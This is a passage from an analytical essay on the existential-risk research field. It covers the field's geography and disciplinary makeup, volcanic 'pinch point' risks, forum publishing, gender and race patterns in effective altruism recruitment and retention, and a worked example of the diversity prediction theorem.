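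The Cambridge centre is still open, and S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, has been its director since March 2025. Her University of Cambridge staff profile, *Sonja Amadae*, lists nuclear war, climate change and AI among her subjects. In May 2026 the university announced an open course on nuclear weapons that it had helped to launch, and Amadae warned of a new arms race (University of Cambridge, *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*, 2026). Sundaram and Mani don't list the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Lab in the United States. The podcast host Liron Shapira credits its founder, the physicist Daniel Holz, with leading the effort to make the field respectable in academia.

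London has gained much of what Oxford lost, mostly in AI. GovAI, an AI governance research centre that began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, opened a new London office in 2025 and planned a larger presence in Washington for 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute is also based in London. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts its staff at 50, compared with 31 at METR, a Berkeley organisation that evaluates AI models, and 19 at Apollo Research, which does similar work in London. By July 2026, a Nature news article, *A global capital for AI safety is emerging*, had described Britain as gaining influence through its AI safety organisations.

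Washington's share of EA Survey respondents has also risen, apart from a spike in 2015, and Elsey and Moss suggest that this reflects a turn towards policy work. If they are right, AI safety is spreading from university towns to capital cities because researchers want to advise the people who work there. Such a shift would do little to spread the field beyond the United States and Europe.

Attempts to count AI safety organisations worldwide have so far produced only rough figures. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, a directory from a small project, lists 117 organisations in 16 countries, but it includes at least one company whose safety work its compilers could not confirm. MATS funded the 2026 survey behind *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, in which a contractor tried to find every organisation in the field and estimate its staff and spending. The notes contain no breakdown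 by place, but they explain why headcounts are unreliable. Some people hold positions at several organisations, often because they fund them, so adding up staff lists counts them more than once. Many websites also belong to projects that one person started and abandoned after a weekend.

An organisation's location is also a poor guide to who funds it. In October 2026 Nvidia, an American chipmaker based in the Bay Area, announced $250 million for AI safety research in Britain. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reported concern that the money would make Britain more dependent on American technology.

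## Which disciplines are present and which are missing

Papers on existential and global catastrophic risk now cover subjects ranging from the ethics of extinction to producing protein from microbes. But philosophers wrote most of the works that define the field's terms, and researchers in other disciplines still cite those definitions. Cremer and Kemp claim that moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels. This is therefore close to true of their influence, but they do not dominate the field's output.

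### What the papers cover

Jehn and colleagues found ten clusters. One contains the field's foundational texts, and the others deal with AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies. AI accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change for slightly less. The food-security papers alone cover the chemical synthesis of food, ways to get nutrition from leaves, and the prospects of island nations after a global catastrophe, topics that mostly fall outside moral philosophy.

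Many of these papers are only loosely connected to the field. Outside the foundations and food-security clusters, authors often mention existential risk as a talking point but write mainly about something else. The clusters also leave out roughly half of the documents from the original search. Jehn and colleagues went through these by hand and found that most of the relevant ones were conceptual works, including many books. The clusters therefore probably make the field look less philosophical than it is.

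According to Sundaram and Mani, most of the Scopus results for both "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" come from the social sciences. But Scopus assigns subjects by journal, whatever the author's training, so a philosopher's article in *Futures* probably counts as social science. *Futures*, a journal of futures studies, is one of the field's most common outlets and publishes many of its foundational papers.

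The two most prolific authors are Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, and neither is a moral philosopher. Baum writes mostly on how to define and analyse catastrophic risks, and Denkenberger on how to feed people after a disaster that blocks sunlight.

### Who wrote the definitions

Influence is more concentrated than output. Jehn and colleagues found that the most prominent works are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he edited with Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of them. Two of these three authors, Bostrom and Ord, are philosophers.

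Cremer and Kemp counted a combined 1,046 citations to Bostrom's 2002 paper and a 2013 successor. They found that other scholars' frameworks for studying the risks were cited much less and offered no alternative definition of existential risk. An engineer who enters the field needs a definition for the introduction, is likely to take it from one of the founding works, and can then write about an entirely different subject. A few philosophers can therefore shape the terms of a literature written mostly by other people.

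A borrowed definition can affect the research that follows. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (2025) takes its definition of global catastrophic risk from Bostrom, Ord and the astronomer Martin Rees. By that definition, an existential catastrophe requires one decisive event, several at once, or a single chain of events, so many small, independent events do not qualify. A public-health researcher might otherwise have started from slow and scattered harms, such as the spread of drug-resistant infections.

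Jehn and colleagues found only two documents in the climate cluster that explore what an existential risk from climate change would be, and neither uses Bostrom's definition. One includes threats to the survival of a single community or even a single person in its definition. The other uses temperature thresholds, with warming above 3°C classed as catastrophic and warming above 5°C as "beyond catastrophic".

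### What the institutes' staff trained in

Nobody appears to have counted the main institutes' staff by discipline, so the evidence on their training is patchy. The Future of Humanity Institute describes its researchers as coming from disciplines such as philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Ethics made up a modest part of its work, even though the institute belonged to a philosophy faculty. Its list of key papers has 62 entries, with 17 under AI safety or AI governance and ten under moral uncertainty, effective altruism, longtermism or ethical theory. Philosophers also wrote many of the papers outside these ethics categories, including Ord's on the atomic bomb and the limits of the observable universe.

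The institute also started small, with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, as Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Outside faculty sat on the appointment panels, and some hires had to show that academics beyond the institute would understand their work. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Sandberg, who had trained in computational neuroscience, explained some of it to the philosophers who interviewed him. He got the job, so the faculty hired from other disciplines. In 2011 and 2012 the institute added two technical researchers on AI safety.

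Researchers in all four disciplines that the institute names can do much of their work with formal models and close argument, without fieldwork or archives. "Dominated by moral philosophers" may therefore be a slightly inaccurate description of an institute that favoured several kinds of abstract reasoning. Cambridge's centre drew on a wider range of disciplines from early on, as its 2018 classification of catastrophes by six specialists shows.

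### How a change of discipline changes the question

Volcanology is one example of what another discipline can add. Volcanologists rank eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, which runs from 0 to 8 and depends mainly on how much material a volcano throws out. In the upper part of the scale, each step means roughly ten times as much. Tambora, a magnitude 7 eruption in 1815, put enough sulphur into the stratosphere to cool the planet and ruin harvests across Europe.

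A researcher working from a list of hazards will ask how likely another eruption of that size is and how bad it would be. Noy and Uher's *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* (2022) takes this approach. It concludes that a magnitude 7 eruption would probably cause a global catastrophe, and that a magnitude 8 eruption could in the worst case end civilisation or cause human extinction. It proposes monitoring, prediction, food reserves and new ways to produce food. It cites an estimate that a global monitoring system would cost $370 million a year and yield at least ten times that in benefits.

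Disaster researchers also ask what lies in an eruption's path and how vulnerable it is. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) ask this about eruptions of magnitude 3 to 6, which are much more common than larger ones. They argue that the world has, for efficiency, concentrated shipping lanes, cables, air routes and factories in a few places near active volcanoes, so a moderate eruption at one of these "pinch points" could do damage far away.

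Mani and colleagues' main example is the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which had a magnitude of only 4. Winds carried its ash over Europe, authorities closed the airspace, and the world economy lost about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was about 100 times larger but cost around $740 million in 2021 prices. The researchers identify seven pinch points.

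| Place | Possible sources | What an eruption could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Taiwan | Tatun volcanoes | Port of Taipei, power supply, chip factories |
| China–North Korea border | Mount Paektu | Flights between Seoul and Japan, shipping in the Sea of Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Mayon, Taal and others | Shipping and at least 17 submarine cables |
| Strait of Malacca | Volcanoes in Sumatra and Java | A route for 40% of world trade, flights around Singapore and Kuala Lumpur |
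| Mediterranean | Santorini, Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei | Submarine cables, ports, the Suez route, European airspace |
| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Mount Rainier, Glacier Peak, Mount Baker | Seattle's airports and seaports, airspace across the northern United States and part of Canada |

Ash from the Tatun volcanoes, on the edge of Taipei in Taiwan, could close the port and cut power to factories owned by TSMC, which made over 90% of the world's most advanced chips when Mani and colleagues wrote. Car makers and technology companies elsewhere would run short of chips, and financial markets would react. An earthquake off Taiwan in 2006 caused similar disruption when undersea landslides severed nine cables in the Luzon Strait. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communication capacity, and eleven ships took 49 days to finish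 the repairs.

These examples show that smaller eruptions can have global effects, but not that one could cause a global catastrophe in the usual sense. The largest loss that Mani and colleagues cite, up to $7.63 trillion of world output over five years, comes from a model of a magnitude 6 eruption at Mount Rainier. That is below the $10 trillion threshold that Bostrom and Ćirković suggested. A similar estimate for Merapi, in Java, is $2.51 trillion. Mani and colleagues define a global catastrophe more loosely, as damage to human welfare on a global scale, and they give no probability that a local failure would grow into something much worse. An eruption's size also matters. *No Place to Hide*, a study of regional resilience to catastrophe, treats magma volume as a major determinant of an eruption's direct global impact, and location as equally important.

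The approach changes what people can do. Nobody can do much to prevent a super-eruption, but a government or company can lay cables along several routes or build a second factory elsewhere. Later papers, such as *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* (2025), examine some of these weak points more closely.

Volcanologists had missed the problem too. Mani and colleagues criticize research on volcanic risk because its discussion of global disaster was mostly limited to the largest eruptions. Hiring a volcanologist might have given an institute a better estimate of how often super-eruptions happen, but the new result came from combining knowledge of volcanoes with knowledge of trade and infrastructure.

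### The missing disciplines

The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* lists six disciplines that the field often neglects: science and technology studies, political science, peace and conflict studies, archaeology, anthropology and sociology. Critics also mention ecology. Most of these disciplines have already contributed something, often from the edge of the field.

Ecologists study how living systems absorb shocks and how they fail. In a 2018 paper, the ecologists Kareiva and Carranza argued that the greatest environmental danger comes from ignorance of how stresses combine and amplify one another. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, connect this to research on mass extinctions, which suggests that ecosystems had already lost resilience before an asteroid or a volcano destroyed them. If so, the size of an asteroid is not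 enough to predict how many species will die.

Researchers in science and technology studies examine how laboratories, funders and governments decide which technologies to build and which dangers to take seriously. Aicardi and colleagues, who studied the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, in this way, considered speculation about general AI premature and a distraction from the social effects of specialised systems. General-purpose AI has since advanced quickly, so that judgement looks worse than it did in 2018, though the social effects they worried about are real. Contributions from neglected disciplines can also be wrong, and need the same scrutiny as any others.

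Political scientists can explain why governments fail to act on a danger that experts agree about. Such work has already had a practical result. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan surveyed how various countries represent future generations in government, recommended a cross-party group in the British parliament, and helped to launch it in January 2018. Peace researchers study how conflicts start and how people end them, which bears on any risk that arises through war. One of them, Noah Taylor, has written a book that brings existential risk into peace and conflict studies.

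Archaeologists and historians have the only long record of societies under extreme stress. Haldon and colleagues surveyed past famines, wars and pandemics and concluded that societies mostly responded on a small scale, treating symptoms in ways that served their elites. This finding probably matters to planners who assume that a government will distribute food fairly after a disaster. The evidence is limited because no past society was as interconnected as the present one.

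Anthropologists can show what protective measures mean to the people who have to follow them. Christos Lynteris traced the medical face mask to the Manchurian plague of 1910–11, where it became a symbol of modern medicine as well as a barrier to infection. Pandemic planners need to understand such meanings because people may accept or refuse a mask for reasons that have little to do with how well it filters air. Jehn and colleagues found Lynteris's paper in their pandemics cluster, so anthropology has some presence in the literature, but probably few people at the field's institutes read the papers in that cluster.

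Even philosophy is only partly present. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods write that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means, although existentialism is a major philosophical tradition. They also object to the field's reliance on probability and technological fixes. It is less clear what an existentialist would do differently about a threat such as an engineered virus.

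When the *Statement on Pluralism* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complained that it was too vague and asked which perspectives were underrepresented and which should stay that way. Its principal author, Gideon Futerman, replied with examples, including a study of the organisations that create the most risk and an account of existential risk that starts from vulnerability. He also guessed that people would have explored pausing AI development much earlier if AI and geoengineering researchers had belonged to one active community. Nobody can test that guess, but it identifies a specific idea the field might have gained, which general appeals to diversity rarely do.

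### Forums and journals

The field relies most on online forums for technical work on advanced AI, which researchers often publish on the AI Alignment Forum. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 attempt to collect AI research from many sources, which found only a small fraction of it in traditional academic outlets. The habit goes back to the field's early years, when the Future of Humanity Institute helped start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in November 2006. The forum LessWrong later grew out of that blog.

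Forums have advantages. Anyone can read them without a subscription and post without a university job, and a reply may arrive within hours instead of months. In the argument over the *Statement on Pluralism*, for example, critics demanded specifics and the statement's main author supplied some in the same thread. Forums also free authors from academic fashion. Sandberg recalls that the institute's early staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

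Researchers in other disciplines are unlikely to see work posted on forums. Jehn and colleagues describe forum posts as essentially lost to everyone outside these communities because scholarly catalogues leave them out. An anthropologist also has little reason to post there, since a hiring committee in her discipline will probably give her no credit for it. Referees from other disciplines don't review the posts before they appear, so a mistake that any specialist would catch may remain until one happens to read the post.

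Regular readers of a forum may in turn know little about other disciplines. In the same thread, the commenter who had asked for specifics also asked Futerman what several abbreviations meant, including the standard ones for disaster risk reduction and for science and technology studies.

Journals are not an easy alternative, because none covers the whole field and *Futures* charges for access. Jehn and colleagues suggest that authors at least post their work on preprint servers, where catalogues can index it, and consider services that review papers outside journals. Publishing this way would be nearly as fast as posting on a forum, but somewhat more formal.

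### Why philosophers came first

When Bostrom founded his institute, the subject had no agreed name and little data. Sandberg points out that academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and this one had none of these. Someone had to define what kind of event counted, explain why it mattered and work out how to reason about something that had never happened, and philosophers are used to such questions.

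Some of their answers are useful whatever one thinks of utilitarianism. For example, nobody would be left to record an event that killed everyone, so the absence of such events from the record is only weak evidence that they are rare. Bostrom, Sandberg and Ćirković developed this point in a 2010 paper on what they called the anthropic shadow.

Another result concerns very small probabilities. In *Probing the improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered what to do when a scientific argument gives a tiny chance of disaster but the argument itself may be wrong. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

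P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose physicists put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance of disaster is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

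Philosophers have also produced some of the sharpest criticism of the field's founding arguments. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges the common view that a high risk of extinction makes it more valuable to reduce that risk. In a simple model, each century that humanity survives has value *v*, and the chance of extinction in every century is *r*. Cutting this century's risk by *d* then has an expected gain of *dv/r*, which shrinks as *r* rises. A cut of one percentage point is worth half a century of human life if the risk is 2% per century, but only five years if it is 20%, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway. The result assumes that the risk stays high. If it falls sharply after this century, a cut today is worth far more.

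Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes Bostrom's principle that people who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their sole priority, arguing that people can also improve the long-run future in other ways. Because the field's priorities rest on philosophical arguments, it needs people who can find the flaws in them.

Philosophers need not keep the leading role. Sandberg describes the institute's aim as finding neglected topics, inventing the concepts needed to study them, and handing the topics on to others as they matured. By that standard, disaster researchers, ecologists and political scientists should have more influence now than in 2005, at least on risks where they have evidence to work with.

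## How recruitment and retention keep a field alike

Existential risk studies could stay homogeneous even if nobody in the field wanted that. People tell their friends about the field, hire candidates whose judgement they trust, and leave if they feel out of place. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from surveys of the effective altruism movement, because it supplies many of the field's recruits. Blogs and forums bring mostly men into the movement, and women who join are slightly less likely than men to expect to stay. White and non-white members are equally likely to expect to stay. There is much less evidence about hiring.

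### Hearing about it

Men are somewhat more likely than women to have heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, a survey of American adults, found that 7.6% of men and 5.8% of women had heard of it, or 3.0% and 2.1% on a stricter test of whether they could explain the term. A 2025 Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 American adults put genuine awareness at 1–2%, and again found it higher among men, and among people who were richer, more educated or aged 25 to 45.

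On the earlier figures, women make up 41–43% of Americans who have heard of effective altruism, but only about a quarter of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey. This suggests that most of the gender imbalance arises after people first hear of the movement, though the comparison is loose because two-thirds of the respondents lived outside the United States.

The 2024 survey also asked where people first heard of effective altruism. The main sources included 80,000 Hours (a careers advice charity), GiveWell (a charity evaluator) and Astral Codex Ten (Scott Alexander's blog). Dashes in the table mark comparisons where Rethink Priorities reported no significant difference.

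| First heard through | Women (%) | Men (%) | Non-White (%) | White (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 25.5 | 15.2 | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours | 19.5 | 14.3 | 22.4 | 13.4 |
| Local or university group | 11.4 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Podcast | 4.4 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.4 | 9.9 | – | – |
| LessWrong | 3.6 | 7.7 | – | – |
| GiveWell | 2.3 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

The survey suggests that personal referral reduces gender homogeneity, even though people tend to know others like themselves. Applied to the 504 women and 1,318 men in the sample, these percentages imply that women were about 39% of those who heard of the movement through a personal contact, 34% of those who heard of it through 80,000 Hours and 12% of those who came from Astral Codex Ten. Referral may still narrow the movement by class, education or outlook. Some of the women may also have joined through men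 who were already members, since 17% of the people who described their contact named a family member, a category that included partners.

### Groups and elite universities

University groups are often the next step. Respondents to the 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of people in or near longtermist work had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20 (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*). When asked what had most increased the good they expected to do, they gave groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard between 40% and 55% of the credit that went to groups of all kinds. Groups at Princeton and MIT had much less effect, although those universities presumably have equally able students. Some groups were newer than others, so the difference probably reflects where an active group already existed.

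Outreach at four universities can therefore shape who enters the field, but its share of the credit is modest. Groups and discussion platforms together received 10–20%, so the four groups received at most about a tenth. Organisations such as 80,000 Hours received far more. By one measure, about 30% of the credit went to individuals, for example for giving advice or making introductions.

The survey is also partly circular, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite, and a funder with contacts at Oxford will tend to know people from Oxford. Rose notes that the survey mainly captured success stories, so it provides little evidence about people put off by a group.

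*Why do EA events attract more men than women?* reports on two focus groups that the organiser ran in 2018 to find out why women stayed away from events in London. One group had four men and the other had three women, including the organiser herself. Both men and women worried about being ill-informed or not clever enough, and the women particularly emphasised the time that events took. The women had occasionally experienced sexual harassment and disliked hearing anti-feminist views, but said these were not a major factor in whether they attended. All seven participants were regulars, so women who had come once and never returned might have answered differently.

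People who live far from a group can take part online. In the 2024 survey, 12% of non-White respondents said the movement's virtual courses had been important in getting them involved, compared with 5.8% of White respondents. A larger share of non-White respondents also said this of the EA Forum (25.4% compared with 16.1%).

### Getting a first post

Effective altruist organisations often ask applicants to be familiar with the movement's ideas, and some recruiters consider whether a candidate identifies as an effective altruist. *EA is too reliant on personal connections* describes how these hiring practices can perpetuate themselves. Employers used to colleagues who share their values may run an organisation on personal trust, without the rules and checks that strangers would need. Hiring someone with different values can then go badly, which gives the employer a reason to keep hiring insiders.

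Lack of money probably keeps some people out of the field too. A few months of unpaid or short-term work can lead to a permanent job, but it's riskier for someone with debts or children than for someone whose parents can help with the rent. American effective altruists are much less likely than American students in general to be the first in their family to go to university. A financial barrier could explain this, but so could heavy recruitment at elite universities, and the EA Survey cannot separate the two.

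Having to relocate affects people from poorer countries most. A researcher in Lagos who wants to work in Oxford or Berkeley needs a job offer and a visa, and a short contract may not qualify them for a visa. Some people do move, and a third of the respondents in Britain came from another country. But nobody seems to have counted the candidates who turned down a post, or never applied, because they could not move. A talented epidemiologist who writes English slowly is also at a disadvantage, though one of unknown size, because the field circulates so much of its work as long forum posts and shared documents.

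Men and women in the movement also aim for different jobs. In the 2024 survey, 13% of women and 7.8% of men gave building organisational skills as their main career strategy. Women were also more likely to choose community building (8.5% compared with 5%) and communications (7.5% compared with 4.1%), while men more often chose research. Even a movement with equal numbers of men and women could therefore supply the field with mostly male researchers. The survey can't show whether women prefer these jobs or expect to be better received in them.

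### Staying

Rethink Priorities asks members how satisfied they are with the community (from 1 to 10) and how likely they are to still be involved in three years (from 1 to 7). The table gives mean answers from the 2024 round and from the previous one, which Sleegers and Moss reported in *EA Survey 2022*. "Others" are mostly women but include non-binary people.

| Question | Year | Men | Others | White | Non-White |
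|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–10) | 2022 | 7.31 | 6.93 | 7.19 | 7.24 |
| Satisfaction (1–10) | 2024 | 7.24 | 6.88 | 7.13 | 7.22 |
| Likelihood of staying (1–7) | 2022 | 5.48 | 5.26 | 5.41 | 5.43 |
| Likelihood of staying (1–7) | 2024 | 5.58 | 5.41 | 5.53 | 5.54 |

The gender gaps are small, but they appear in both years and remain after the analysts control for factors such as age and engagement. There is no significant gap by race, but "non-White" is a broad category, and one group's bad experience could disappear in the average. Only 34 Black respondents answered the satisfaction question in 2022, too few to say much about them.

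Members' priorities were a better predictor than gender of whether they expected to stay. In 2022, members who more strongly favored longtermist causes over causes such as global health were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.25) and more likely to expect to stay (0.29). The gender gap in expecting to stay is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.1. If people act on these intentions, those who doubt longtermism will leave faster than those who accept it, and the people who remain will agree with one another more each year, even if recruiters reject no one.

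All these answers come from people who were still involved enough to fill in a survey. In each round, about 85% expected to stay, but the survey would miss anyone who had already left in disgust.

### The cohort puzzle

In the 2024 survey, people who joined the movement recently included more women and fewer White people than those who joined long ago. More diverse recruitment could explain this difference, but so could higher departure rates among women and people who are not White.

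In an invented movement, 35% of each year's recruits are women, and each year 12% of the women and 8% of the men leave. Of 100 recruits, about 12.6 women (35 × 0.88<sup>8</sup>) and 33.4 men (65 × 0.92<sup>8</sup>) remain after eight years, so women are about 27% of the group. A survey would show 35% women among newcomers and 27% among people who had joined eight years earlier, even though recruitment had never changed. If the movement recruited the same number of people each year, women would make up about 32% of the remaining members who had joined within those eight years, and that share would stay the same from one survey to the next.

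The real data on gender look much like this. The 2022 survey showed the same difference between old and new cohorts, yet women's overall share was almost identical in 2017 and 2024. If the movement had been recruiting a steadily larger share of women, their overall share should have risen. Women's slightly weaker intention to stay also fits the idea that they leave at a higher rate than men, but a gap of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale doesn't show how many people leave.

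For race, changed recruitment is a better explanation than differences in retention. White and non-White members are equally likely to expect to stay, and the White share of the whole movement has fallen since 2017, though by an uncertain amount. The share of respondents introduced by 80,000 Hours, which is especially important for non-White recruits, also rose from 3–5% in 2014 and 2015 to almost 16% in 2024.

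That growth complicates the explanation for the gender imbalance. LessWrong introduced 39% of respondents in 2014 and fewer than 10% in 2024, so a heavily male route into the movement has shrunk while a more balanced one has expanded. The movement may therefore have become better at recruiting women while losing more of them. Tracking people who joined in a single year, such as 2018, through several surveys would help to test this. If women's share of that cohort falls from one survey to the next, women are leaving the movement, or at least ceasing to answer the survey, faster than men.

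### The controversies of 2023

Two events early in 2023 might have driven people away. In January, Bostrom apologised for a 1990s email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Many readers thought the apology rejected the slur more clearly than the claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, condemned what he had written. In February, *Time* magazine published several women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in the movement. CEA's community health team later asked Rethink Priorities to run a survey on harassment, which Moss (2023) introduced that December in *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*.

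Any effect of these events is hard to separate from that of the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors. Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 members in December 2023 and early January 2024. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. Over the previous year, 39% had become less engaged and 29% more engaged.

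Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 38% mentioned justice, equity, inclusion or diversity, the most common reason. A few thought the movement paid too much attention to such issues. Only 3% gave scandals involving harassment as a very important reason, compared with 13% for FTX, so the complaints about diversity were probably more about the movement's general character than about the events of 2023. Rethink Priorities had advertised this survey alongside the one on harassment, which may have attracted people who were unusually concerned.

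*Time* published its article between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, and comparing them shows no lasting effect on the women who answered. The gender gap in satisfaction hardly changed, and the gap in expecting to stay narrowed slightly. But the number of women who took part fell by 47%, from 950 to 504, while the number of men fell by 39%. Some women may have left because of the reports, and the survey would have missed them, though the fall in women's share is also small enough to be noise. White and non-White members were equally satisfied both before and after Bostrom's email, but this comparison also leaves out anyone who quit or decided never to join.

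### Gaining influence

To stay in the field, researchers need grants, senior allies and decision-makers who will listen to them. Because the field has few large funders, anyone who worries about offending one has a reason to keep quiet. Cremer and Kemp say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over *Democratising Risk*, which had more than 20 reviewers and went through 28 versions. They report that some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely for fear it would offend major funders.

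Several funders replied in public. One said that such criticism would not count against its authors or their institutions in his funding decisions. Another said that whoever had predicted Open Philanthropy's anger did not speak for it. The head of a smaller fund invited critics to apply. Open Philanthropy's description of its talent-development programme, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, lists critics among the people it hopes to support.

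These assurances are some evidence against deliberate retaliation. They do less to reduce the fear of it, because a junior researcher may decide not to write a critical paper long before any funder would see it. Cremer and Kemp reported that people thanked them privately and agreed with them but did not want to be named. This account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, and some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was badly argued. One commenter said that funders should withdraw support from people who repeatedly argue badly. But funders who share the field's assumptions would then have to judge which criticisms of those assumptions are badly argued.

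### Selecting for shared values

Effective altruists use "value alignment" to mean agreement with the movement's values, and many look for it in colleagues. Cremer (2020), in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, argues that this preference comes from the aim of doing the most good with each pound or hour. People who already agree waste less time arguing about basics. But they also tend to share assumptions that nobody in the group thinks to question, so they are less likely to notice mistakes.

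Cremer describes a loop that reinforces similarity within the field. Leaders choose staff and grantees who think as they do. Members admire the leaders' intelligence, so someone who disagrees deeply risks looking too slow to understand. Critics leave or never join, and their absence makes the shared view look better supported than it is. Cremer could not find a concise public definition of "value alignment", although employers and funders were using the term.

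Cremer's best evidence concerns moral theory. In the 2019 EA Survey, 81% of respondents favoured consequentialism, 7% virtue ethics and 3% deontology, which bases ethics on duties. Among philosophers the figures were 23%, 18% and 25%. Effective altruists therefore agree to an unusual degree, but selection by employers may not be the cause, since a movement devoted to doing the most good will appeal to consequentialists. Cremer says the rest of her account relies on her own experience between 2015 and 2020, and that she doesn't know how strong the mechanism is.

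One commenter on her post argued that longtermists are more like an interest group for future people than a body that will decide humanity's future. The commenter added that nearly every ethical theory opposes extinction, so a group working to prevent it can reasonably value efficiency over breadth. Another commenter thought that a young community needs strong agreement at first and can broaden later, whereas a vague one may never attract talent or agree on anything. Few people would object if a climate charity refused to appoint a director who doubted climate change.

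The comparison with an interest group is convincing for the field's aim but less so for its research. An interest group for future people still has to know whether engineered viruses or nuclear war threatens them more, and agreeing that extinction is bad does not help answer that question. Employers can ask applicants to care about preventing catastrophe without asking them to accept total utilitarianism or rank AI first. According to one commenter, some members had already narrowed the meaning of "alignment" from really wanting to work out how to do good to believing that extinction matters most.

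*Organizational alignment* makes the best case for a stricter hiring test. Employers can easily check a salesperson's sales but not the quality of research on priorities for the long-term future, so they need staff who will pursue the right goals without supervision. This argument is sound about motivation, but when results are hard to measure, shared errors are also hard to detect, and employers most need colleagues who will dispute the premises. Selecting for commitment to the work while seeking out disagreement about its conclusions would meet both concerns, if recruiters could distinguish commitment from agreement in an interview.

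### Barriers or different interests

Some groups may also be underrepresented because they are less interested in the field. Surveys of people new to effective altruism have mixed results. In the Kagan and Fitz survey, women were more supportive than men after reading a description of the movement that compared spending $40,000 to provide guide dogs for blind people in America with $20 operations to reverse the effects of trachoma, a blinding disease. If women like the basic idea at least as much as men do, lack of sympathy for it can't explain why only about a quarter of members are women.

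Longtermism may appeal more to men. In Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary*, men rated explicit longtermist views significantly higher than women did, although the sample was small and many of its demographic estimates were imprecise. A woman who joins the movement out of concern about trachoma may therefore be less likely than a man to move on to extinction risk. That would help explain why the research field is more male than the movement, and why women are a little less satisfied with a community that has given longtermist causes so much attention. It would not explain why women remain slightly less satisfied after the analysts control for members' priorities.

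The movement has also never reached many people who are sympathetic to its ideas. In *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet*, 42.9% of students said they could imagine changing career to do the most good possible, but only about one in ten of those students already knew what effective altruism was. Saying yes to such a question requires no commitment, and only 22 students clicked on a link to sign up for a newsletter. Even among those 22, only three had known of the movement before.

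Women's share of applicants to the MATS fellowship has risen too fast over two and a half years to be easily explained by a change in women's underlying interest in AI safety. The subject became far better known in that time, and publicity and outreach probably explain more of the rise. This suggests that the earlier, lower share was not a fixed measure of how many women wanted to do the work.

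## When a varied group outperforms a uniform one

Recruiters who select for agreement may make a field less accurate, but only under certain conditions. Mathematical models show that a varied group can outperform a group of better individuals if its members' mistakes offset each other, or if each member can make progress where others get stuck. In the same models, experts often do better when skill carries over between problems. Large studies of scientific papers find that mixed teams get somewhat more citations, but they can't establish that the mix is the cause.

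### Averaging guesses

The simplest result concerns groups that average their members' guesses. The social scientist Scott Page popularised it as the diversity prediction theorem. If *t* is the true value, *x* is a member's guess and *m* is the average of all the guesses, then

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)².

The left side is the group's squared error. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second is the variance of their guesses, which measures how widely they spread around the group's average. The equation follows from writing each member's error, *x* − *t*, as (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*). Squaring this and averaging over the members gives the two squared terms plus a cross term, which is zero because the members' differences from the average add up to zero.

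The table shows three groups guessing a quantity whose true value is 10.

| Guesses | Average guess | Average squared error of members | Variance | Squared error of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 6, 8, 16 | 10 | 18.67 | 18.67 | 0 |
| 2, 6, 7 | 5 | 29.67 | 4.67 | 25 |

Everyone in the first group guesses too low, so averaging removes little of the error. The members of the second group are less accurate individually, but the guess of 16 exactly offsets the two low ones. The third group is the first with the person who guessed 8 replaced by someone who guesses 2. Its variance is seven times as large, but the group's error rises from 9 to 25 because the new guess is also too low, and by more than the others.

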